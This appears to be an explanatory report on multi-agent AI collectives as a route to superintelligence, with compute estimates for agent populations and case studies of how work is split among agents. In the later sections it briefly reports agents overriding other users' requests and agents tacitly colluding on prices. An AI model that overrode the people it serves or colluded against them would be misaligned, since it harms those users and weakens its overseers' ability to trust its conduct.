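# Multi-agent AI systems as a route to superintelligence: how many agents can be coordinated, and what limits them

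## What a collective of AI agents is, and why it might become superintelligent

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that work together on a common task, usually by splitting it into parts. Most of these programs now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers see such groups as a route to superintelligence because a company or a research field can do things that none of its members could do alone, and copying software is far cheaper than hiring and training people. If an AI system reached the ability of one typical person, a very large number of copies might together outperform the best human organisations, even if no single copy became smarter.

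### The parts of a collective

The basic component is the language model, which *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function that takes in one sequence of tokens and puts out another. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Every model has a context window, the most text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a window of 1,000,000 tokens, or about 750,000 words, though a model's reasoning often gets worse well before the window is full.

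A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model writes a request for a tool, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another tool, which can take dozens of rounds. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who puts datasets in a folder and asks how the minimum wage affects employment. The agent inspects the data, writes and runs code, revises its estimates and reports one. Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its examples of what an agent does.

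An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A collective, often called a "swarm" in the press, is a group of agents working on a common task. In a simple arrangement, one agent (the coordinator) divides the task and merges the results, and the other agents (the workers) each do a part.

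One reason to split work among several agents is that long jobs overflow the context window. A single agent must then replace its history with a summary or a selection, and as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, whatever it leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps. Workers each have their own window, so together they can keep more material in context than one agent can.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as one typical person across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on almost all tasks.

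### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The idea that a group could count as superintelligent owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguished three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a computer emulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the biological original and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon.

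A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. The difference is like the one between people and other animals, in that a chimpanzee would not produce a thesis even with ten thousand times as long to think.

EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller minds, none of which has to be remarkable, that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. One of Bostrom's examples of ordinary collective intelligence, retold in Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligence* (2023), is the building of a space shuttle, where different engineers work on different components. A present-day aerospace firm is not superintelligent by this definition, because Bostrom measured the threshold against what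 collectives could already do in the early twenty-first century.

Bostrom also argued that the three forms suit different tasks but that any of them could eventually produce the others. The collective form therefore matters even for problems that need a single smarter mind. A large group of human-level agents might be unable to solve such a problem directly, but could eventually design a mind that can.

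### The argument from organisations

The case for AI collectives starts from the fact that organisations outperform their members. Genewein and colleagues point out that a modern research institution can take on problems across many disciplines that a single polymath cannot. But organisations are slow to use this greater ability. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum, Target responds only as fast as the employee who happens to be there. The company was probably much smarter than any one employee when it worked out its procedures and incentives, but that may have taken months or years.

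The next step is that AI agents would make unusual members of an organisation. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve:

| Advantage | What it consists in |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's models can take in several books within seconds |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power allows faster thinking, or more lines of thought at once |
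| Working memory and memorisation | An AI system can hold and recall far more than a person can |
| Independence from hardware | The same system can move to faster or more efficient machines, perhaps even while it runs |
| Lossless copying | Operators can copy a system together with its memories, and can start, pause or restore copies as they need them |
| Sharing of experience | Copies can store, exchange and replay records of what they did; identical copies can even pool the updates from their training |

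Speed and memory would help a single AI system as much as a group. Claude Fable 5 writes about 65 tokens per second according to Tirmazi and colleagues, or roughly 2,900 words a minute, which is far faster than any human author. Hardware independence helps a collective mainly because operators can run copies on whatever machines they have.

A collective of AI agents can't do without the ability to copy its members. Copying an agent built on a language model is fairly simple, because its working memory of a job consists mostly of accumulated text: instructions, its own responses and the results of its tools. A second instance with the same weights, the same text and access to the same files starts from the same point. Gunsilius and colleagues used this in an experiment that wouldn't work with a human economist, who would remember earlier attempts. After an agent had finished a statistical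 analysis, they reset it and ran it again on subsamples of the data, to find out how often it would choose the same analysis when the results looked favourable.

Copying also removes the delay of training new people. Genewein and colleagues think that increasing the number of artificial researchers about twentyfold could take hours if their operators redirect existing computers, or weeks if they install new ones.

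A collective of language-model agents comes much closer to perfect copying than to a shared mind, because agents can so far share experience only to a limited extent. Models in use generally have fixed weights, so what an agent learns while working does not change the model. The agent can pass on its findings as text, but other agents have to fit that text into their own context windows. Genewein and colleagues also warn that a record of someone else's decisions can be insufficient for learning to make such decisions.

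An organisation of AI agents could have the division of labour that makes human organisations powerful, with far more members and much less delay. Its operators could train one specialist and then start as many copies of it as the work required. The organisation might also need fewer layers of management. Human organisations have deep hierarchies partly because people communicate slowly. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

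They then imagine millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster. They write that it "seems hard to argue" that this would not be the step from AGI to ASI. They are probably right, but the example combines Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence with his speed form. A billion minds that each think a thousand times faster would be formidable even if they cooperated badly, so the example is much weaker evidence of what numbers alone would achieve.

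### One route among four

Genewein and colleagues treat collectives as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. Another is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. A third is a paradigm shift, in which researchers find a method substantially different from today's, which trains large neural networks to predict text and then refines them. The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do that research better.

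Of these, only scaling has a historical record that forecasters can extrapolate. Paradigm shifts are nearly unpredictable, and recursive improvement could accelerate rapidly or stall. Collectives are hard to forecast mainly because nobody understands very well how new abilities emerge from many interacting parts.

Unusually, the collective route doesn't need better models. Running more instances of a system doesn't make any of them more intelligent, so the whole gain has to come from how they work together. Genewein and colleagues see this route as a fallback in case individual systems stall near human level. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed that AI systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones, which could cause such a stall. The group argues that a collective might still get beyond human level. That could happen on tasks limited by a shortage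 of labour, but if no member can form a new concept, it isn't obvious why a million of them could.

The routes can also reinforce each other. A large collective of competent AI researchers would be one way to start recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a slower version within the collective, in which agents specialise, specialisation saves resources, and the saved resources support more agents and further specialisation. Human societies grew more capable partly in this way. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that current AI collectives mostly don't work like this. Their specialists are often the same general-purpose model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel.

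Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) are more confident about specialisation. In *Position*, they argue on theoretical grounds that a system of specialised agents can learn a varied set of tasks from far fewer examples than one general model needs. Their basic derivation assumes that the tasks divide cleanly and that assigning each one to the right agent causes negligible error, but dividing and assigning tasks are the hard parts when a collective faces a new and messy problem.

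### Whether intelligence is social by nature

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, members of a research team at Google, make a more sweeping case for collectives in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an editorial published in *Science* in March 2026. They think the traditional picture of superintelligence, a single enormous mind improving itself, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that intelligence has always come from interaction between different perspectives, and that even "human-level" intelligence is an unclear standard because human intelligence is already a collective property.

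Evans and colleagues base their argument partly on history. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of that knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the wider economy, so in their view the system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect AI to continue this pattern. An agent with a difficult problem can already start copies of itself, give them subtasks and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine that a copy that gets stuck could start its own group.

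The rest of the evidence comes from inside individual models. In an earlier study, the team examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often resembled a debate, with questions and checks from several points of view, although nobody had trained the models to reason this way. By strengthening the conversational pattern, the researchers found that it accounted for the models' better accuracy on hard problems.

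This result is awkward evidence for collectives because each debate took place within a single instance. If one model can produce several useful perspectives by itself, a second agent has to contribute something else. The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they brought together people who knew different things, while copies of one model start with the same knowledge and blind spots. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of identical models can become more than the sum of its parts. Evans and colleagues make a good case that organisations can be smarter than their members, but they give much less reason to think that copies of one model would make a good organisation.

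### The premise that can fail

All of this requires each member's work to add to what the others do. *Superintelligence 5* lists three handicaps of a collective compared with a single faster mind. Someone has to be able to divide the task into parts that members can work on at the same time. The members have to communicate, which is usually harder between minds than within one. And the group can't finish an indivisible piece of work as quickly. For example, a person who thinks and acts ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately finish only a little sooner than one, because they mostly repeat each other's work.

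Human science is a rough test, though the reading group's members disagreed about how to interpret it. One member had counted the discoveries in four lists of significant advances and reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. They guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, which would mean the extra scientists added roughly nothing. The explanation offered was that a scientific community can absorb only so much, however much its members produce.

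Another member, who had worked on graphene, blamed a shrinking supply of easy problems. The early experiments were simple, and each success meant the next experiment had to be harder. This member also doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without affecting progress, which the first member's view seemed to imply.

The count is weak evidence because a list of significant advances measures what people noticed and remembered. If attention is limited, the list will stay about the same length however much science gets done. But the two explanations lead to different expectations for AI. If human science is slow because people can't keep up with each other's results, agents that read several books in seconds might do much better. If the easy discoveries are running out, a million agents will face the same harder problems that human scientists do, and faster reading will be of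 limited help.

Genewein and colleagues also leave this open. More agents need correspondingly more computing power and energy, and larger groups need more orchestration and bureaucracy. They write that the returns from adding agents could start to diminish quickly, depending on how fast those overheads grow, and that it is not yet clear on which kinds of problem a larger group would do any better.

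## How many agents can be run at once

The number of agents that a set of chips can run at once is the total number of tokens per second the chips can produce, divided by the number of tokens per second each agent uses. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems might exist soon after the first one, uses a more general version that divides total computing power by the computing power needed to run one AGI.

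Both numbers are hard to estimate because the output of a given set of chips depends on which model they run, how much text each agent has in its context window and how fast the agents have to work. Careful estimates can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred.

### A worked example

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a detailed estimate of the maximum number of agents. Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch AI's own index in May 2026. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

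Dividing that output among agents requires several assumptions:

- All 3.4 million chips serve this one model, in racks of 72, and none of them trains new models.
- Each agent gets 35 tokens per second, or about 1,600 words a minute. Epoch AI considers this roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable.
- Agents write without pausing, although real ones often wait for a tool to finish.
- The chips store each of the model's trillion weights in half a byte, which makes 500 gigabytes in total.
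- A small "draft" model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses all at once, which speeds up the writing.
- For every 1,000 tokens it writes, the model first reads 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens from scratch.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output of all the chips, in tokens per second | Agents at 35 tokens per second | Agents per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 12,000 |
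| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 3,600 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 300 |

Agents mostly belong in the lower two rows. Epoch AI cites evidence that coding agents read about 25,000 tokens per request on average, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

Using stronger models would reduce the number of agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit margin, so the model might cost around four times as much to run. That would leave roughly 4 million to 45 million agents in the lower two rows. On the other hand, the example leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power and all chips sold since 2025.

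The last assumption is also too pessimistic for agents. Most of what an agent reads at each step is text from the step before, so the chips can save the results of processing that text and reuse them. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) is a speed test for coding agents with contexts of a million tokens, in which the chips could reuse saved results for over 95% of the input. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, also reports that most of the tokens agents use go to rereading. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion. But storing the saved results takes memory, so with reuse the limit becomes memory instead of arithmetic.

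### Why memory can run out before arithmetic

A model first processes all the input in a request at once and stores the results in a "KV cache", which works like notes on the text so far. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, along with the cache of each agent they are serving.

Fetching data usually takes longer than calculating with it. Suppose 200 agents share one GB200 rack, each with about 8,000 tokens of context, and each writes 1,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's formulas, before any adjustment for real-world inefficiency, the rack needs almost a second to move the data and at most a tenth of a second to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

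Operators put many agents on the same chips because one reading of the weights can serve them all, so adding an agent barely slows the others at first. This benefit ends when the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. In Epoch AI's simplified model, that happens at about 870 agents per rack with 8,000 tokens of input each, or 130 agents with 25,000. Beyond that point, the rack's total output stays the same and each agent gets a smaller share. The first row of the table has 12,000 agents per rack, far beyond that point, and each can still run at 35 tokens per second.

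The caches also take up memory. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of context, or 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and the weights take up half a terabyte, which leaves room for about 2,900 agents with the longer context. If they could all reuse their caches, the figure in the last row of the table might rise from 300 agents per rack towards 2,900, but it couldn't go higher without more memory or smaller caches.

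Even those 2,900 agents would strain the memory's bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from it. Reading the whole memory once takes 23 milliseconds at the advertised rate. But Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 real test runs and found that chips achieved only about 30% of that rate, so one reading would take nearly 80 milliseconds. A full rack could then take about 13 steps per second, even if its arithmetic were faster. It would reach 35 tokens per second only because the draft model lets it write several tokens per step.

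Part of the missing 70% is probably time that chips spend exchanging data. A single chip in these racks has less than 200 gigabytes of memory and can't hold the whole model, so operators spread the weights over several chips, which must pass intermediate results to each other for every token. Epoch AI also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step. After all these corrections, its estimate for a GB200 rack fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

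Counting arithmetic operations can therefore be a misleading way to estimate how many agents a fleet can support. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents, by this index, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.

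### Many slow agents or a few fast ones

The same chips can also run fewer agents at a higher speed, but their total output falls sharply. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes speed tests. A rack of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips handled 1,536 requests at once and wrote 31.9 tokens per second for each, or about 49,000 in total. With five requests, the same type of rack ran each one about five times as fast, at 160.9 tokens per second, but its total output fell by a factor of about 60, to roughly 800 tokens per second.

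The reason is again that reading the weights takes about as long for five agents as for several hundred. Running only five requests at once is an extreme case that leaves most of the rack idle, and an operator would normally choose a number in between. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models these choices. For a given cost per token, it finds the way of grouping requests and dividing a language model among chips that gives the highest speed.

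An agent's speed also has a limit, however much the operator spends. With a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, an agent can't take more than 200 steps per second, even if it has the whole rack to itself. This matters for the idea of a billion minds that each think a thousand times faster than a person. The operator has to pay for both speed and number from the same budget, and the price per agent rises steeply with speed.

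Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that people think at about 380 words per minute, so even a slow agent, running at 35 tokens per second, produces words about four times as fast as a person thinks them.

### How fast the supply could grow

Genewein and colleagues combine three trends to forecast growth in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year.

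If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would be 10 billion (10^10) times larger after ten years. For every instance that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

That number shouldn't be taken as a forecast of the agent population, because growth in investment alone contributes a factor of about 9,500 over the decade. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres, and 9,500 times as much would be many times the world's annual economic output. The trend could only continue that long if AI made the economy grow enormously.

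Genewein and colleagues describe a more cautious case that leaves out growth in investment. Better hardware and algorithms would still make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper every year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. After ten years, an operator with a constant budget could run about a million times as many agents of today's ability.

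This case is easier to believe, but it depends heavily on the threefold gain from algorithms. Researchers have measured that gain over a long period for training models, whereas the number of agents that can be run depends on the cost of running models. Genewein and colleagues cite a similar rate for running open models, but nobody has yet observed that rate for a full decade. Prices have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but some of that drop comes from competition between sellers.

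Small changes in the yearly rate make a large difference after ten years. The first two trends imply that the supply of hardware grows 3.75-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a similar rate, 3.4-fold a year, for the number of tokens that the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the total after a decade would be about 560 million instead of 10 billion.

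Energy could slow growth well before then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Their power use tripled each year, while their computing power quadrupled. If power use tripled every year for five more years, OpenAI alone would draw about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States.

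The supply of fast memory is another constraint. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats it as the current bottleneck in making AI chips. Agents also compete with other uses of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing around tenfold a year, about three times as fast as supply, which would push up the price of running large models.

Larger models are probably the most important limit on how many agents can run at once. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, and that a large share of useful work might require them. This is especially likely where people compete, as in cyber-defence, because an agent that uses little computing power is of little use against an opponent with a better one. If the agents worth running need ten times as much computing power, the increase cancels a year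 of growth in the optimistic case and about 20 months in the cautious one.

### How the published forecasts compare

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of AI instances. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fictional company that automates AI research runs 200,000 agents in parallel. Weigang, Brom and Siefert (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain*, contrast that number with the few dozen agents used in research at the time.

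Both populations look small next to the one in the worked example. At 300 agents per rack, 200,000 agents would need about 48,000 chips, or 1.4% of the 3.4 million. A million would need 7%. The agents in these forecasts are much more capable than Kimi K2.6 and would presumably need more computing power, but even if each needed ten times as much, 200,000 of them would fit on about 14% of the chips. That would be harder for a single company, since the leading laboratories don't use most of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. Still, the supply is growing quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's stock to grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips to 100 million by the end of 2027.

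Li and Bye expect far larger numbers. They estimate how many chips manufacturers could build with the fast memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable models of October 2026, or about 1.9 billion based on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents can work through nights and weekends, Li and Bye equate the more capable agents with 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

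Those comparisons are in hours, but an agent might produce much more or much less work in an hour than a person does. Epoch AI tried to measure work instead when it estimated how many workers OpenAI's hardware was equivalent to in 2025. OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens, that output was equivalent to 80 million workers. But in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

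Epoch AI estimated that 7 million agents could be run at once, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. An older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, would have given about 100,000.

Each agent in the worked example writes 35 tokens per second, or about 3 million a day. By the same conversion, it counts as 13 people based on the speed of human thought, but as somewhere between 0.4 and 4 people based on METR's tasks. The second comparison is more useful because it measures finished work, and on that basis millions of agents are still equivalent to a very large workforce.

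All of these forecasts count how many agents chips can run, not how many can work together. Google said in 2026 that it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI guesses that about 130 million of those were output tokens, equivalent to nearly 4 million instances each producing 35 tokens per second. Those instances summarise web pages and answer questions for separate users, and almost none of them are connected. Getting them to work together would require a task with millions of useful parts and a way to combine the results. The groups of agents that have worked on a single task so far are far smaller.

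## How work is divided among agents and put back together

Most multi-agent systems work on a task in a cycle. A coordinator, or the group itself, splits the task, assigns the parts and gives each worker the information it needs. When the workers finish, the group merges the results, resolves conflicts between them and decides what to do next.

Any of these steps can fail. The failures are easiest to see in software, where programmers' tools record every change and who made it.

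### What can go wrong at each step

A task is easy to split when its parts don't depend on each other. Bhabra, in *The swarm that designs itself*, describes a security audit at Doubleword, a company that runs AI models for its customers. The program being audited had 512 files, and a coordinator could give different files to different workers because no worker had to wait for another. Building a program from nothing is much harder to split, because the parts have to fit together and nobody has yet decided exactly how. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI expects most economically important tasks to divide into parts that need little shared context, but treats the true share as an open question.

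Work can also be divided badly. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) warns that companies often give each team its own worker agent, so the collective copies the company's organisation chart. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) gives the example of separate agents for invoices, shipping and returns. A customer who wants to return a late parcel that came with the wrong invoice would need all three.

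A multi-agent system has to keep track of which agent has taken which job, or two agents may do the same one. If the record is out of date, a job can stay reserved for an agent that stopped hours ago. The system can also use the wrong number of agents for a task. Epoch AI mentions a tendency to start 50 agents for a simple one.

Each worker starts with an empty context window, so it has only the information the coordinator sends and what it can look up. A worker that gets too little information will guess, and its guesses may contradict those of other workers. Sending everything to everyone avoids this, but then every worker has to read the whole project.

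In the Doubleword audit, giving each worker only its own files saved a large number of tokens. The files contained 2.4 million tokens. A single agent built on Claude Opus used 27.7 million tokens to cover about 7% of them, and 95% of that was text the agent had already seen, resent to the model at every step. Bhabra projected that the full audit would take about 300 million tokens and cost about $300. A group of workers built on Kimi K2.6 finished it with 5.6 million tokens for about $6.70. Part of the difference in cost comes from the cheaper model, and Bhabra doesn't compare how many real flaws the two set-ups found. Workers that see only a few files each could easily miss a flaw that depends on how distant parts of the program interact.

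Other agents see little of what a worker learns during its task. Doubleword's workers return only their findings and a short status line. This saves space in the coordinator's context window, but the coordinator can't notice a bad assumption that a worker left out of its report. KIberblick, summarising Anthropic's advice, describes every handoff between agents as a summary that loses some detail.

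How hard it is to merge agents' results depends on the kind of work. Combining a hundred reports mostly takes careful reading. Programmers merge code using version control software such as Git, which stores every version of a project. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone has to choose between the versions or write a new one. Other conflicts are harder to find. If two agents use different date formats in two different files, Git merges both without a warning and the program fails later.

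Finally, the system needs a way to decide whether the job is done. The programmer Willison describes an early project by Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, in which a "judge" agent decided this at the end of every cycle. Doubleword's coordinator can send out another wave of workers to fill gaps. A group with no agent in charge of this decision may never stop. Blockchain News, reporting on guidance from Anthropic, warns of loops in which agents keep responding to each other's updates without getting closer to a result. The suggested remedy is a time limit, or a rule that ends the work once the results stabilize.

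### Four forms of organisation

Who makes these decisions depends on how the group is organised. The simplest form has one coordinator and a set of workers. The coordinator sends instructions to the workers and collects their results, and the workers never talk to each other. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work, which for most applications is this one.

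The coordinator's context window limits the size of such a group. If 1,000 workers each return a report of 1,000 tokens, the reports alone fill a window of a million tokens. The coordinator is also the only link between the workers, so one worker's discovery helps the others only if the coordinator notices it and passes it on.

Agents can also work as equals who message each other or leave shared notes. This removes the bottleneck at the top, but the agents then have to agree on who does what. The programmer kiankyars (2026) had six agents build a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, this way. Each agent claimed a task by creating a "lock file" that marked it as taken, did the work, updated the shared notes and claimed another task. Of the group's 154 commits, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or dealt with locks that agents had left behind. That is a lot of coordination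 for six agents, although these commits are tiny and probably took up much less than half of the agents' effort.

Agents of equal rank work together better when they don't need each other's work. In a study for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. According to 冷眸's retelling of the study in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), the agents chose where to look and gradually developed their own tools and specialities. But when the parts of a task depended on each other, groups sometimes avoided conflict by separating their work so strictly that they hardly cooperated. The researchers found that agents often work well when they treat another agent as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but have more trouble with a peer that has its own goals and no fixed rank.

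Coordination gets harder still when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. Appointing a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped with the shared budget, partly by restoring the structure of a coordinator with workers. Requiring agents to read their messages before ordering rescued many failed attempts at the food orders.

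In a market, nobody has to assign the work. One agent posts a job, others bid with a price and perhaps a delivery time, and the first agent picks a bid and pays for the result. The agents need to know little more than this about each other. Such an agent economy makes most sense when the agents belong to different owners, since nobody has to take orders from someone else's coordinator. It could also grow very large, because no single agent has to keep track of everything.

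But a market only works for jobs that a buyer can describe in advance and check afterwards, and many parts of an unfinished project are too vague for that. It also needs sellers who compete. In the pricing experiments that 冷眸 describes, agents colluded on prices without talking to each other, just by reacting to public signals. Agents built on the same base model also tended to make the same choices, which caused congestion even when each choice was reasonable by itself. A million copies of one model would be an extreme case of both problems. 冷眸 thinks agents will need institutions of their own, including identities with reputations, limits on what each agent may do, and very fast arbitration.

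Much of the work in human economies happens inside firms rather than through markets. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) cites the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why firms exist. In Lin's summary, coordination costs grow faster than the work itself, so organisations settle into layers of limited units instead of having everyone talk to everyone.

In a tree of coordinators, the agent at the top splits the task into large pieces, the coordinators below it split those further, and the agents at the bottom do the work. If every coordinator manages ten others, three levels of coordinators can manage 1,000 workers and six levels can manage a million, while each coordinator still reads only ten reports. But each added level means another summary on the way up, and each summary can lose information. Agents in distant branches may also never hear of each other, even though their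 work has to fit together.

### Cursor's old and new swarms

Cursor has tested such a tree in unusual detail. In January 2026 it reported that an earlier swarm had spent almost a week writing a web browser with over a million lines of code. Lin, who works at Cursor, calls the browser a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software, and Fortune (2026) described it as buggy, incomplete and expensive. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, one of the swarm's problems was an "integrator" agent meant to resolve conflicts between workers, which created more bottlenecks than it removed.

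In July 2026, Cursor compared the old swarm with a redesigned one. Both had to build SQLite in the programming language Rust from SQLite's 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor graded the results using an existing test suite of millions of database queries with known answers. The agents didn't know the suite existed, and Cursor's staff checked the finished code for cheating and shortcuts.

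The new swarm consists of planners, which split up and delegate the work, and workers, which carry it out. Planners never write code, so details don't fill up their context windows, and workers can use their whole window for one narrow job because they never plan. Lin suspects that saving context this way helps the swarm more than working in parallel does.

Tools made for people became a problem when hundreds of agents used them. Git locks parts of a project while it records a change, which rarely bothers a single programmer. The browser swarm peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour on Git. Cursor therefore wrote its own version control system, which peaked at about 1,000 commits a second. At such rates, Cursor encountered failures that human teams don't often have.

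Dividing planning among agents can lead to "split-brain design", in which two planners that don't know about each other build the same thing in different ways. Planners that do know about each other can interfere with each other by making competing edits. Cursor had the agents record their design decisions in shared documents. Code that follows from a decision has to refer to the document, and the compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, checks the reference.

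When two edits collided, a neutral third agent resolved the conflict. Some files kept growing because they were edited so often, so workers could flag a bloated file for an outside agent to split up. The workers had learned to leave a project's core code alone, which is sensible when they join an existing human project but unhelpful when they are still writing the core. Cursor therefore let them break things on purpose by changing code outside their own area and relying on the compiler to carry the change into the rest of the program.

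Cursor also tried a "field guide", a set of notes that the agents maintain and that every agent receives when it starts. The models' weights don't change as they work, so the guide lets later agents benefit from what earlier ones found out. The guide has a fixed limit on its number of lines.

The runs that used Grok 4.5 for both planners and workers give the clearest picture of the improvement:

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
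|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 in under two hours | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages of code | 54, including three separate ones for SQL | 9 |

Cursor paused the old run because conflicts were accumulating faster and faster. In that run, 1,173 agents had edited the most contested file. The new run averaged only about eight commits a minute over its first two hours and passed 80% of the tests after four hours. A peak of 1,000 commits a second is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work a collective is doing.

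Cursor tested four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, compared with between 11% and 77% for the old one. The new swarm eventually passed all the tests with every combination. It also wrote much shorter code. With Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually got a perfect score, but the old one used 64,305 lines for its database engine and the new one used 9,908.

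The two swarms used the same models and had the same time limit, so the better organisation probably explains most of the difference. But SQLite is a favourable test, because its manual describes the finished product in great detail and its source code is public, so the models may have learned much of it in training. Both swarms had these advantages, so they can't explain why the new one beat the old one, but a swarm with a vaguer goal would have less to guide it. The graded runs also compare only swarms, so they can't show whether a single agent would have managed the job.

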